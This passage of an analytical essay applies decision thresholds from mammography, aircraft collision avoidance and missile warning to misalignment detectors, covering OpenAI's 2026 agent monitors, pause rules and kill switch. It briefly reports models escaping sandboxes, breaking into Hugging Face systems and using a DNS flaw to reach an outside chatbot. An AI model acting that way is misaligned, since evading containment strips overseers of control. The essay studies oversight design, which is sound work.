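The extra detections are interval cancers, which would otherwise have been found between screening rounds. A recall rate of 2% would also have found another 0.54 cancers per 1,000 two years earlier than the programme did. Including those, raising the rate to 2% takes about 13 extra recalls for each cancer found sooner, and going from 2% to 3% takes about 63. With or without them, the benefit of extra recalls falls steeply after 2%.

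The Dutch programme adopted a 2% target as a result. Sechopoulos, Abbey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening*, report that by 2011 it was recalling 2.14% of women and detecting 6.3 cancers per 1,000, 40% more than Otten and colleagues had predicted. They suspect that readers in the earlier study behaved differently because they knew that no patient depended on their decisions. The programme had also replaced film with digital mammography by then. *Delayed breast cancer diagnosis after repeated recall at biennial screening mammography* compares Dutch women screened in 1997–2006 with those screened in 2007–2016. Recall rose from 1.2% to 2.8% and detection from 5.0 to 6.6 per 1,000, or one extra cancer for every 10 extra recalls. The lower threshold does not explain all of the increase in detection, since the equipment changed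 too.

A newer study, *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026), measured the trade-off during ordinary work. Twenty-one Dutch radiologists reading mammograms in 2019 swiped a tablet to rate, on a continuous scale, how suspicious each one looked. The researchers then checked which women were diagnosed with cancer within two years. With 40,829 readings, including 315 of women with cancer, they could calculate what would have happened at any threshold.

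Individual radiologists flagged 2.26% of mammograms. Flagging one percentage point more would have found 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 women screened, or one for every 34 extra women flagged. Flagging one point less would have missed 0.65 more per 1,000, or one for every 15 fewer women flagged. The number of additional cancers found per extra woman flagged therefore drops at about the current threshold, and van der Waal and colleagues conclude that the programme has the balance roughly right.

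That conclusion is reasonable but does not follow from the curve alone. The bend is where extra recalls start to find far fewer cancers. Whether 34 women should go through further tests to find one more cancer depends on B and C, which the researchers did not measure. Van der Waal and colleagues acknowledge that the recall rate is ultimately a matter of policy.

### Reading the costs back from practice

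American radiologists set a much lower threshold for recall than the Dutch programme does. *National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography*, which covers 1.7 million mammograms from 2007 to 2013, gives an average recall rate of 11.6% and 5.1 detected cancers per 1,000 mammograms, or about 22 false alarms for every cancer. In the 2019 Dutch data, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the programme recalled 2.33% of women and detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000, or fewer than 3 false alarms for every cancer.

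*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a 2025 review, reports that the gap persists, with American recall rates around 10–12% while organised European programmes generally aim for 3–7%. But a comparison of European programmes between 2013 and 2017, which van der Waal and colleagues cite, found recall rates ranging from 2.9% to 19.8% at a woman's first screening and from 1.4% to 9.6% at later ones.

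Detection rates alone cannot show which country has chosen the better threshold. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026) reports 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women screened, well above the American and Dutch figures. But the British programme screens women every three years, so more cancers have time to develop between rounds.

Researchers can, however, estimate how much a country's radiologists appear to value detecting a cancer. *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography* (Abbey, Eckstein and Boone, 2013) assumes that American radiologists already use the best threshold, so the slope of the ROC curve at that point must equal the odds against cancer times C/B. It then solves for B/C. In its data, 0.59% of women had cancer, which makes the odds against it about 168 to 1, and the slope was close to 1. The paper's preferred estimate of B/C was 162,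 which means that American radiologists behave as if finding one cancer were worth 162 false recalls. The break-even probability is then about 0.6%. Other ways of fitting the data gave ratios from 66 to 227.

The same reasoning gives a much higher threshold for the Netherlands. If Dutch radiologists flagged half a percentage point more women, about 2.8% of the additional women would have cancer. If they flagged half a point fewer, about 5.4% of the women no longer flagged would have it. Their break-even probability must lie between those figures, so they act as if finding one cancer were worth between 18 and 35 false recalls. If an American and a Dutch radiologist agreed that a woman had a 1% chance of cancer, the American would therefore recall her and the Dutch one would not.

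The method's weak point is its assumption that current practice is optimal. If American radiologists recall extra women because they fear lawsuits, the estimated value of finding a cancer will partly reflect that fear. Kaivanto and Steel therefore treat such ratios as values that would justify a threshold, which may differ from people's reasons for choosing it. *Comparative Statistical Properties of Expected Utility and Area Under the ROC Curve* (Abbey, Gallas and colleagues, 2014) also warns against applying the American ratio to other countries or medical tasks.

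Even so, the method would be a useful check on AI developers. Suppose a company stated that missing a misaligned model was 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, but delayed releases only when misalignment was more likely than not. Its conduct would imply that it considered the two errors equally bad. Outsiders could point out the inconsistency without knowing the company's motives, provided it published the probabilities it acted on.

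### Letting a computer set the alarm rules

Aviation engineers have gone further and built the costs of each error into the alarm itself. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes how engineers had written the rules of TCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system, by hand over many years. They simulated encounters between aircraft, found the ones that went badly and adjusted the rules. Over time they lost track of why some rules existed, and corrections to one part had unexpected effects on others. One later revision made only a few changes but took nearly six years.

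Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed that engineers should specify how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how costly each outcome is. A computer could then work out when to issue an alert. This approach became the basis of ACAS X, the system designed to succeed TCAS.

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes an aircraft system whose designers assigned a cost to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They also assigned costs to issuing an alert, strengthening it and reversing it, for instance from "climb" to "descend". For each possible situation, a computer finds the action with the lowest expected total cost from then on and stores it in a table. In flight, the equipment looks up the best action once a second.

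This differs from the simple formula because the system can also wait and alert a second later, when the danger may be clearer. In a head-on encounter between two level aircraft, ACAS X usually alerts later than TCAS. If the aircraft are 500 feet apart vertically, a normal separation in some American airspace, TCAS always alerts but ACAS X does not.

With the first set of costs, the system issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS, including ten within 21 seconds in one simulated encounter. The engineers raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of any second reversal infinite. They made nine rounds of such changes in fifteen months.

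Across millions of computer-generated encounters, the final version had an estimated collision risk 59% lower than that of TCAS. Near mid-air collisions fell to 1.5% of the number expected with no system, compared with 3.6% for TCAS. Holland and colleagues also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters and reported 59% fewer alerts than with TCAS (50% in one passage), including 28% fewer of the disruptive alerts to climb or descend.

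ACAS X could reduce both kinds of error because it made better use of the evidence, including how uncertain each aircraft's position was. The costs assigned to each error then determined the balance between the errors that remained. The engineers kept changing these costs until the alerts seemed safe and acceptable to pilots, so they were not really measurements of harm.

An AI developer could choose costs in the same way, by trying a set, checking which past cases would have caused an alarm, and revising any costs that gave absurd results. However, it would have few confirmed cases of serious misalignment to replay, whereas Holland and colleagues had an enormous number of real encounters. They could also use the laws of motion to calculate which encounters would have ended in a near collision. A developer has no comparable way to calculate what would have happened if it had ignored an alarm.

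### When both errors could be catastrophic

The formula is much less useful for missile warning, where either error could kill millions of people. The break-even probability is 91% if starting a nuclear war by mistake is ten times as bad as failing to respond to a real attack, and 9% if it is one tenth as bad. Nobody can measure such harms accurately enough to choose between these figures.

Which error is worse depends on military assumptions. A counterattack cannot stop warheads already in flight, so B is only the advantage of launching at once over launching after the first explosions. If submarines could retaliate anyway, that advantage is small and almost no alarm would justify an immediate launch. A commander who expected the first strike to destroy every means of retaliation might estimate B to be much higher.

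The base rate is also hard to estimate. If 1 serious alarm in 10,000 came from a real attack, and the two errors were equally bad, the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. No one can show that a warning system achieves that, because there has never been a real attack on which to measure its sensitivity. With so many unknowns, adjusting the threshold is a poor way to make the system safer, and a less drastic response to an alarm would probably help more.

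### What the errors cost in AI

Most responses to a misalignment alarm are far less drastic than a missile launch. The costs of error are nonetheless hard to estimate, and they fall on different people:

| Who bears the cost | False alarm that restricts a harmless model | Miss of a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Lost revenue, idle staff and computers, ground lost to competitors | Sabotaged research, security breaches, lawsuits, lost customers |
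| Customers | A wait for a better model, or the loss of one they rely on | Deceptive answers, faulty code, fraud |
| Everyone else | Delayed benefits, such as medical research; perhaps a lead for a less careful developer | Cyberattacks and, at worst, harm from an AI system that no one can stop |

The developer bears much of the cost of a false alarm, but a large part of the harm from a miss may fall on others. Suppose a false alarm costs the developer $20 million by delaying release for a month, while releasing a misaligned version costs the developer $30 million and everyone else $350 million. If the developer considers only its own losses, delay is worthwhile when the probability of misalignment is above 40%. If it counts everyone's losses, the threshold falls to 5%. When an alarm is 27% likely to be true, a developer acting in its own interest would therefore release a version that the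 public would want held back. This is a strong reason for outsiders to know the threshold, and perhaps to help set it.

Supporters of a lenient threshold can also point out that a delay ends, while some of the harm from a misaligned model may be permanent. Rare disasters can make up most of the expected harm. Suppose that every misaligned version would do $10 million of harm. The $20 million delay would then break even at a 67% chance that the model is misaligned. If 1 in 1,000 misaligned versions would instead do $100 billion of harm, the average harm rises to about $110 million and the break-even chance falls to 15%. If 1 in 100 would, the average is about $1 billion and the break-even chance is 2%. More thorough testing of the detector would not show which of these assumptions is right.

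One argument for a strict threshold is that a lenient one produces more false alarms. Even at a 5% false-positive rate, the invented detector has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm over 20 harmless versions. If its scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, accepting a 20% rate would raise its sensitivity from 90% to 98%. For every 1,000 versions tested, the developer would catch one or two more misaligned ones and investigate 147 more harmless ones. Staff who kept finding nothing would have good reason to take the next alarm less seriously.

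Requiring strong evidence before halting may also make promises to halt easier to keep. A company that must halt work on weak evidence has an incentive not to make the commitment, or not to run sensitive detectors. If it does halt and its rivals don't, a less careful developer may take the lead. The false alarm would then harm the public as well as the company, which would narrow the gap between the company's break-even probability and everyone else's.

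Much of this disagreement comes from people having different responses in mind. The worries about rivals and broken promises are serious when an alarm would stop a company's main training run for months, but they matter little when it would only add a few days of testing. For such minor responses, C is small and fairly easy to estimate, and the argument for a lenient threshold seems clearly stronger. When the response is highly disruptive, the choice depends on the probability of disaster, and estimates of that probability are too uncertain for either side to claim that the arithmetic supports its position.

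### Who should decide what an error costs

Weighing these errors against each other requires moral judgments. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid such judgments, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. Anyone who accepts a hypothesis must decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

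One could object that the people who build a detector have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should run, and that a formula makes their opinions look like measurements. Kaivanto and Steel describe an early response along these lines by Richard Jeffrey, who proposed in 1956 that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it. For AI, the detector team would report a 27% probability of misalignment and someone else would decide what to do.

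That division of labour is useful because it lets executives, regulators or the public argue about the break-even probability without having to understand the detector, but it does not remove value judgments from the technical work. Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, pointed out that researchers also make such judgments when they classify their data, for example when they decide whether a borderline tumour counts as malignant. Similarly, before anyone can calculate a misalignment detector's sensitivity, someone has to decide whether a model that exaggerates its own success counts as a case of misalignment. A monitor that pauses sessions automatically also needs a threshold before it starts running, so its builders cannot leave every decision until later.

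Any threshold implies some ratio of costs, so a developer that leaves the costs unstated and picks a customary threshold still makes a value judgment, without noticing it. Kaivanto and Steel make this point about the 5% false-positive rate that many sciences accept by convention. Researchers apply that rate to all kinds of questions, though it is optimal only for particular combinations of base rate and costs. On the bell-curve assumption, a 5% rate would be right for the invented detector at a 2% base rate if catching a misaligned version were worth accepting about 29 false alarms. At a base rate of 0.1%, a catch would have to be worth nearly 600.

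Rough numbers can still be useful. Responding to the 27% alarm is worthwhile whenever B is more than about 2.7 times C. Someone who thinks catching a misaligned version is worth 5 unnecessary delays would delay the release, and so would someone who thinks it is worth 500. They would need to resolve their disagreement only if the alarm were much weaker or C were much larger.

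## Matching the response to the strength of the alarm

An alarm from the invented detector justifies a week of extra testing but not scrapping the version. If a policy allows only one response to every alarm, the developer will therefore often respond wrongly. Scrapping every flagged version throws away nearly three harmless versions for every misaligned one. If the developer runs the extra tests instead, a barely suspicious version gets the same week of testing as an extremely suspicious one.

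Those two versions can be very different. Under the bell-curve assumption, the probability of misalignment is 3% for a score exactly at the detector's threshold, 39% for a score one standard deviation above it, and 92% for a score two standard deviations above it.

### Two thresholds for three choices

Doctors can often order a test before deciding whether to treat a patient. A test is worth its cost and risk only if the result could change that decision. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two probabilities of disease that determine whether to withhold treatment, test or treat. Below the lower one, the "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment. Above the higher one, the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without further tests. Between the two, the doctor should test and let the result decide.

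The same reasoning works for an AI developer. As before, P is the probability of misalignment, B is the benefit of a drastic response to a misaligned version, and C is the cost of that response to a harmless one. Let T be the cost of a further test, s its sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. Compared with doing nothing, the other two choices are worth, on average:

respond at once: P × B − (1 − P) × C

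test first, respond if positive: P × s × B − (1 − P) × f × C − T

Testing first is as good as doing nothing at the lower threshold, and as good as responding at once at the higher one:

testing threshold = (f × C + T) / (f × C + s × B)

test-treatment threshold = ((1 − f) × C − T) / ((1 − f) × C + (1 − s) × B)

For scrapping a version, B and C were both 49 units, and the week of testing costs 1 unit. Suppose the tests identify 90% of misaligned versions and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. The developer should then release the version if the probability of misalignment is below 12%, scrap it if the probability is above 88%, and test it in between, so a version at 27% should be tested. If the tests' errors are unrelated to the first detector's, a bad result would raise the probability to 77%, well above the 50% break-even point for scrapping, and a good result would lower it to 4%.

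The size of the middle zone depends on the test:

| Second test | Test above | Scrap without testing above |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, costs 1 unit | 2% | 98% |
| 90% sensitivity, 10% false positives, costs 1 unit | 12% | 88% |
| Same accuracy, costs 10 units | 30% | 70% |
| 70% sensitivity, 30% false positives, costs 1 unit | 32% | 68% |
| 90% sensitivity, 10% false positives, costs 20 units | never worthwhile | 50% |

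The earlier break-even figure of 2% for the extra week assumed that testing would always prevent the harm. It takes a stronger alarm to justify a fallible test, because some of its positive results lead to scrapping a harmless version. With the tests in the third and fourth rows, a 27% alarm would not justify even the testing. The last row has a single threshold because it has no middle zone.

These formulas suit a model version that is kept out of use during testing. A model already in use may do harm in the meantime, which makes testing first less attractive and narrows the middle zone from both ends. Pausing the model while staff investigate can restore the zone, but it interrupts the model's work. Much of alarm system design involves finding an interim step like this that is quick and causes little enough disruption.

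### Traffic advisories and resolution advisories

Pilots have seconds rather than a week to respond, but the aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS still gives them two levels of warning. TCAS updates the distance and altitude of nearby aircraft once a second, according to Kuchar and Drumm's *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007).

TCAS then estimates the time to the closest approach, which engineers call tau. For two aircraft flying straight at each other, this is the distance divided by the closing speed. At a closing speed of 900 knots, aircraft nine nautical miles apart have 36 seconds left. If one is catching up with the other at 100 knots, 36 seconds corresponds to only one nautical mile. An alarm based on distance alone would come too late in the first case or needlessly early in the second.

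If TCAS predicts a collision within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, it issues a traffic advisory. A voice announces "traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns into a yellow circle. The pilot can look for the aircraft, talk to the controller and prepare to manoeuvre.

If the danger grows, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. TCAS simulates both a climb and a descent and picks the one that gives the greater separation. It then looks for the smallest change in vertical speed that will keep the aircraft far enough apart. In one example, an aircraft descending at 1,000 feet per minute only has to slow its descent to 500 to pass at least 400 feet from the other. If that stops being enough, TCAS can strengthen the instruction, up to a climb of 2,500 feet per minute, or in some circumstances reverse it.

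Above 20,000 feet, the two warnings come at about 48 and 35 seconds. Between roughly 1,000 and 2,350 feet above the ground, they come at about 25 and 15 seconds. Aircraft near airports fly closer together on purpose, so the longer warning times would produce many more unnecessary alarms there. The shorter warnings leave a pilot at low altitude less time to react when the danger is real.

The traffic advisory resembles the middle zone in the medical model. But while a doctor waits for the test result before treating, TCAS issues the resolution advisory whether or not the pilot has found the other aircraft, because by then there is no time left to search. The pilot can check only between the two warnings, a gap of about 10 to 15 seconds depending on altitude.

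Even the upper level of alarm sounds fairly often. Around Boston, Kuchar and Drumm recorded 1,725 resolution advisories in about 190 days, or one for every 116 flight hours. Pilots can tolerate that rate because a brief climb or descent is only a small disruption, but no government could accept it for an alarm that might start a nuclear war.

### Missile-warning conferences

American missile warning deals with this by adding people as the evidence grows stronger. Around 1980 it did so through a ladder of telephone conferences. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted the conferences held between January 1979 and June 1980 in a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee:

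| Conference | Purpose and participants | Number in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conference | Duty officers assess launches and other sensor readings | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference | Command centres assess a possible threat | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | Senior commanders join, and forces may take precautions | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | The president and the most senior advisers join | 0 |

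Routine conferences, the lowest level, took place about seven times a day. Conferences about a possible threat, the second level, took place about twice a week, and threat assessments, the third, once every four or five months. The first threshold could therefore be very low without anyone calling the president several times a day.

The ladder also separated precautions from retaliation. In one of the false alarms of June 1980, bomber crews boarded their aircraft and started the engines, then shut them down again. This meant the bombers could launch sooner if the attack was real, without committing anyone to a counterattack. Even a reversible step like this carries some risk, because an adversary who notices it may mistake it for the start of an attack and begin preparations of its own, which could lead to an escalation that the first side can't reverse.

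A Russian alarm went further up the chain of command on 25 January 1995, after scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the crews. The warning passed from the radar station to the military's central command and then to the electronic briefcases through which Russia's leaders can authorise a nuclear strike. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his for the first time. Within minutes it was clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and no one ordered a launch.

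This alarm reached the head of state, which none of the American alarms in Hart and Goldwater's count did. The only step left was the decision to launch, which would have been irreversible. Specialists disagree about how close Russia came to launching, and some suspect that later accounts exaggerate the danger. Either way, Yeltsin had only a few minutes to consider the warning. A ladder of responses gives much less protection if an alarm can pass most of the steps before anyone has had time to check it.

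### How OpenAI grades its alarms

OpenAI monitors its own AI agents in a similar way. In March 2026, the company described a monitor that covered 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic. The monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company's most capable model at the time, to read everything an agent had seen, written and done. It sorted suspicious sessions by severity and sent the more serious ones to people within 30 minutes. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company reserved the top level for rare cases such as coherent scheming. Teams responsible for safety oversight and security incidents reviewed moderate cases.

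The roughly 1,000 moderate alerts in five months average about seven a day, almost the same as the rate of routine missile display conferences. People can examine that many cases properly. But no real session triggered the top-level alert, so we can learn little from these figures about how the company would handle a serious case.

By August, OpenAI had built a system with more stages for use in training and evaluation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. The probes run at every token, a small unit of text, and pass anything suspicious to the slower stages, which use more computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers.

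Arranging detectors in a sequence can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose each of three stages passes on 5% of the harmless sessions it examines, and their errors are independent. Of ten million harmless sessions, 500,000 would get past the first stage, 25,000 past the second and 1,250 past the third. But each stage can also discard real cases. If each passes on 95% of them, only 86% reach the end, and no later stage can recover a case the first one discarded. The first stage should therefore pass sessions on readily, since a false alarm at that point uses only some computing.

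The January issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research, describes similar arrangements at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In both, a probe that needs little compute screens the traffic, and a language model examines what the probe flags. But those systems are designed to detect users who want help with weapons or cyberattacks, and neither addresses the possibility that a model might learn to evade the probe.

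When the August system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff who thought an alarm was probably false but could not prove it would therefore have to stop a training run. The rule sets a low threshold for pausing without requiring anyone to agree on a numerical one.

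The 30 minutes teams have to decide may still be too long. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes after the monitor detects something, so the whole process can take an hour. One of the company's models took about that long to find a way out of its sandbox.

### When the alarm concerns a customer's agent

Outside developers who build on OpenAI's models get a weaker version of this protection. According to OpenAI's guide for them, *Misalignment monitoring*, a flag means someone should review the agent's actions. It does not establish that the agent went against its instructions or that the user broke a rule. The monitor can still stop the conversation before anyone reviews it.

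That combination is reasonable when a stop does little harm, and it follows the same logic as recalling a woman for more tests after a mammogram even though she probably doesn't have cancer. But a stop can be hard to undo, because OpenAI provides no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped and tells developers not to retry the blocked work automatically. The monitor also runs alongside the agent, so the agent may have deleted a file before the alarm sounds, and stopping the conversation does not restore it.

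The response also depends on how the customer connects to the model. Some connections let the monitor follow a conversation and block it. Others allow only an alert, and an older interface has no misalignment monitoring. The same behaviour can therefore be blocked, trigger an alert or get no response, for technical reasons unrelated to how dangerous it is.

### Pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped work on a larger scale several times in 2026:

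| Period | What stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Frontier models running in research clusters, where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | Models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into systems of the AI company Hugging Face |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The same incident, and early evidence of Astra's ability in cyberattacks |
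| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A research model in training reached the outside world |

OpenAI varied how much work it stopped. After the July incident it restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then examined each type of work separately before letting it resume. In August it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold so it could first gather evidence about the model's behaviour, while smaller runs continued. These are sensible intermediate steps, though OpenAI seems to have chosen them as it went along.

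The September case tested the new procedures. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's November document on managing risk, gives the timings. An agent working on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Stopping the job took two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed.

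The detector and the first human response were therefore quick enough, and the delay came afterwards. A promise to pause within half an hour is of little use if nobody can carry it out.

OpenAI has since described a central system for stopping jobs, which according to its *Control Room* halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. As 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains, the monitor sends the job's identification number to the system, and the job's next request for model output fails. Researchers no longer have to build a stop function into each program. If the system breaks down or someone tampers with it, all such requests fail until it is working again.

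The monitor can raise an alert or pause the job directly, depending on the risk. Only a direct pause avoids waiting for a human decision, because the 35 seconds start when the order arrives.

### What developers have promised

These procedures are more specific about misalignment than the developers' formal safety policies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes the usual design of such policies, in which the developer tests for dangerous capabilities before release and prepares safeguards in tiers. The paper recommends that design for the warning phase of China's emergency planning. The tiers are clear, but they are based on what a model can do rather than on signs that it is misaligned.

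OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a typical example, requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union, in some cases also applies to models used only inside the company, if the risk is that a model might get around human oversight. That risk is closer to misalignment, but the framework still addresses what a model could do and doesn't set a level of evidence for concluding that a model is doing it.

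Google DeepMind's policy comes closest to a graded set of responses to misalignment. Its 2025 versions set two levels for instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out covert ways of undermining human control. For the first level, they suggest an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning. The second level is for models that could evade such a monitor, and Google said the safeguards for it needed further research. The levels depend on whether a model has this ability rather than whether it uses it, so an alarm that a model was actually deceiving its developers would not by itself move it up a level.

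During 2025, Anthropic's policy also used a capability as its trigger. Once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, the policy required a written case about the risks of misaligned goals. In February 2026, the company revised the policy, dropping its promise to halt development unilaterally if its safeguards fell short and putting more weight on regular public reports about risk.

So none of these policies sets out what the company will do if a detector puts the probability of serious misalignment at 5%, 30% or 90%. The closest is OpenAI's 30-minute rule. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) presents it as a requirement to pause immediately, but OpenAI writes that the teams "are expected to" do so in the "current implementation", so the company could change the rule without breaking a promise. The rule also applies to security breaches, which a model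 that quietly gave poor answers to safety questions might never commit.

Intentions are harder to measure than capabilities, which is one argument for leaving the policies vague. A company that promised a specific response to a 30% probability of misalignment would have to defend a number it cannot calculate well. It could instead define the levels by kinds of evidence. It might start a review after one suspicious session, restrict the version after repeated deception in different settings, and halt training if a second method corroborated the finding. Developers already have people and tools for each of those steps.

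OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six reports, covers how the company tracks, investigates and publishes cases. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose a case for publication, and the internal safety group settles disagreements. The reports give outsiders some evidence of what the alarms have found, but the framework does not bind the company to any particular response.

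### How low the threshold for a reversible step can be

The graded systems share the rule of thumb that weak evidence is enough to justify a step that is easy to undo. The break-even formula supports this. If an unnecessary response does a hundredth as much harm as a necessary one does good, a 1% probability of misalignment is enough to justify responding.

If the average pause does more good than harm, so do half a million of them, because the benefits add up along with the lost time. That lost time is a common objection to pausing, and it can be large. If a pause wastes ten minutes of a user's time, 500,000 false alarms waste about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work. The total is a reason to pause less only if repetition makes each alarm more harmful or less useful than the one before, for instance because reviewers fall behind or users start to approve everything without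 reading it. Both are likely at that volume, so a developer should count the total number of alarms before settling on a threshold for one of them.

Delay is a more serious problem. A developer can restart a paused training run, but it cannot recover the two weeks. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its security work that summer, while The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. A company may therefore lose its position in the market because of a technically reversible pause, and each extra day probably does more damage than the one before. A sensible rule would let a weak alarm justify a pause of hours and require stronger evidence to extend it to weeks.

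A step that is easy to reverse may also achieve very little. If an agent has already sent confidential data to a stranger, pausing the session is easy to undo but almost useless. B is then close to zero, and the fact that the pause is easy to undo is not a reason to choose it. Actions like sending that data need to be checked before the agent takes them. OpenAI asks employees who use its coding tool to run it with an automatic reviewer that judges risky operations and refers them back to the user. This is slower for everyone, but the check happens before the damage.

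Small steps can also replace a larger decision. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praised OpenAI for suspending internal use of its long-running model and publishing the details, but rejected monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer to models that keep trying to get around restrictions. Each response to an alarm might be correct by the arithmetic for a single session, yet a company could pause a session, clear it and continue hundreds of times without anyone asking whether the model itself should be in use.

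To prevent this, alarms from separate sessions have to count towards a decision about the whole version. OpenAI already does some of this by reviewing alerts from internal use before a public release, looking for changes in the underlying model's behaviour. This process would be stronger with a limit fixed in advance, such as a full review of the version after the third confirmed case of the same kind. Without a limit, staff who have dealt with the first two cases successfully may see the third as more evidence that the safeguards work.

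## Confirming an alarm with independent evidence

An alarm from a second detector can raise the probability of misalignment a lot or very little, depending on whether that detector makes the same mistakes as the first. After an alarm from the invented detector, the probability of misalignment is 27%, too low to justify scrapping the version. If a second detector has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, its alarm multiplies the odds by 18 again and raises the probability to 87%.

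Now suppose the detectors share some weaknesses, so that the second one repeats half of the first one's false alarms and confirms 95% of its true ones. A second alarm then raises the probability only to 41%, still below the 50% that scrapping requires. Per 1,000 versions, the second detector sorts the first one's 18 true and 49 false alarms like this:

| Second detector | True alarms it confirms, of 18 | False alarms it repeats, of 49 | Probability of misalignment if it also sounds | Probability if it stays silent |
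|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% | 4% |
| Overlapping errors | 17.1 | 24.5 | 41% | 4% |
| Exact copy of the first | 18 | 49 | 27% | (never silent) |

How much a second alarm adds depends on how the second detector performs on cases that the first has already flagged. The overlapping detector repeats 50% of the first one's false alarms, so its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 95% over 50%, or 1.9. It may still flag only 5% of harmless versions overall, so its published error rates could be identical to the independent detector's. To push the probability of a real problem above 50%, it would have to repeat fewer than about 35% of the first one's false alarms.

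An overlapping test is still somewhat useful. When it doesn't sound, the probability falls to 4%, just as it does with the independent detector, but this happens for only half of false alarms instead of 95%. Requiring two alarms also misses real cases, as any sequence of detectors does. Even with independent errors, both detectors would sound for only 81% of misaligned versions.

Even a good confirmation test may not be enough when the condition is rare. Swets and colleagues describe HIV screening at a company where about 0.3% of employees had the virus. Testers would normally follow a positive result with a more conclusive, more expensive test. By a 1991 estimate, an employee who tested positive on both still had only a 13% chance of being infected.

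Those figures imply that the two positive results together had a likelihood ratio of about 50. Swets and colleagues also quote infection rates for other groups, from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. The same pair of results would mean a 1.5% chance of infection for the donor and a 98% chance for the clinic visitor. A developer who requires two detectors to agree therefore still has to estimate the base rate.

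### Why a biopsy is stronger than another image

Repeating a suspicious mammogram removes some errors. If two layers of normal tissue overlapped and looked like a lump, an X-ray from another angle will probably separate them. But a scar that resembles a tumour may well resemble one from every angle. An ultrasound adds a different kind of evidence, because it can show whether a lump is solid or full of fluid.

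A biopsy goes further because doctors define cancer by its cells, and a pathologist can examine those cells directly under a microscope instead of inferring the disease from an X-ray, as a radiologist does. Most things that make healthy tissue look suspicious on an X-ray do not affect how its cells look.

The two tests are not completely independent, because the doctor usually guides the biopsy needle by X-ray or ultrasound. If the needle misses the lump, the pathologist may see only healthy tissue. Doctors therefore check whether the biopsy result explains what the image showed, and may repeat the biopsy if it doesn't. Pathologists also disagree about some borderline growths. A biopsy still settles most cases, which no test of an AI model's aims can yet do.

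### Two kinds of sensor, and one computer

American missile warning also relies on two kinds of evidence, infrared from satellites and radar tracks from the ground. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, call this an important cross-check when the data are ambiguous. A heat source on the ground can look like a launch in satellite data, but it will not produce a radar track. An old rocket body falling out of orbit can look like a missile on radar, as one did on 3 October 1979, but it has no burning engine for the satellites to detect.

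A second sensor of the same kind gives much less protection against false alarms than an independent source of evidence. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, other satellites gave the same warning as the first while radar showed nothing, according to the London think tank Chatham House.

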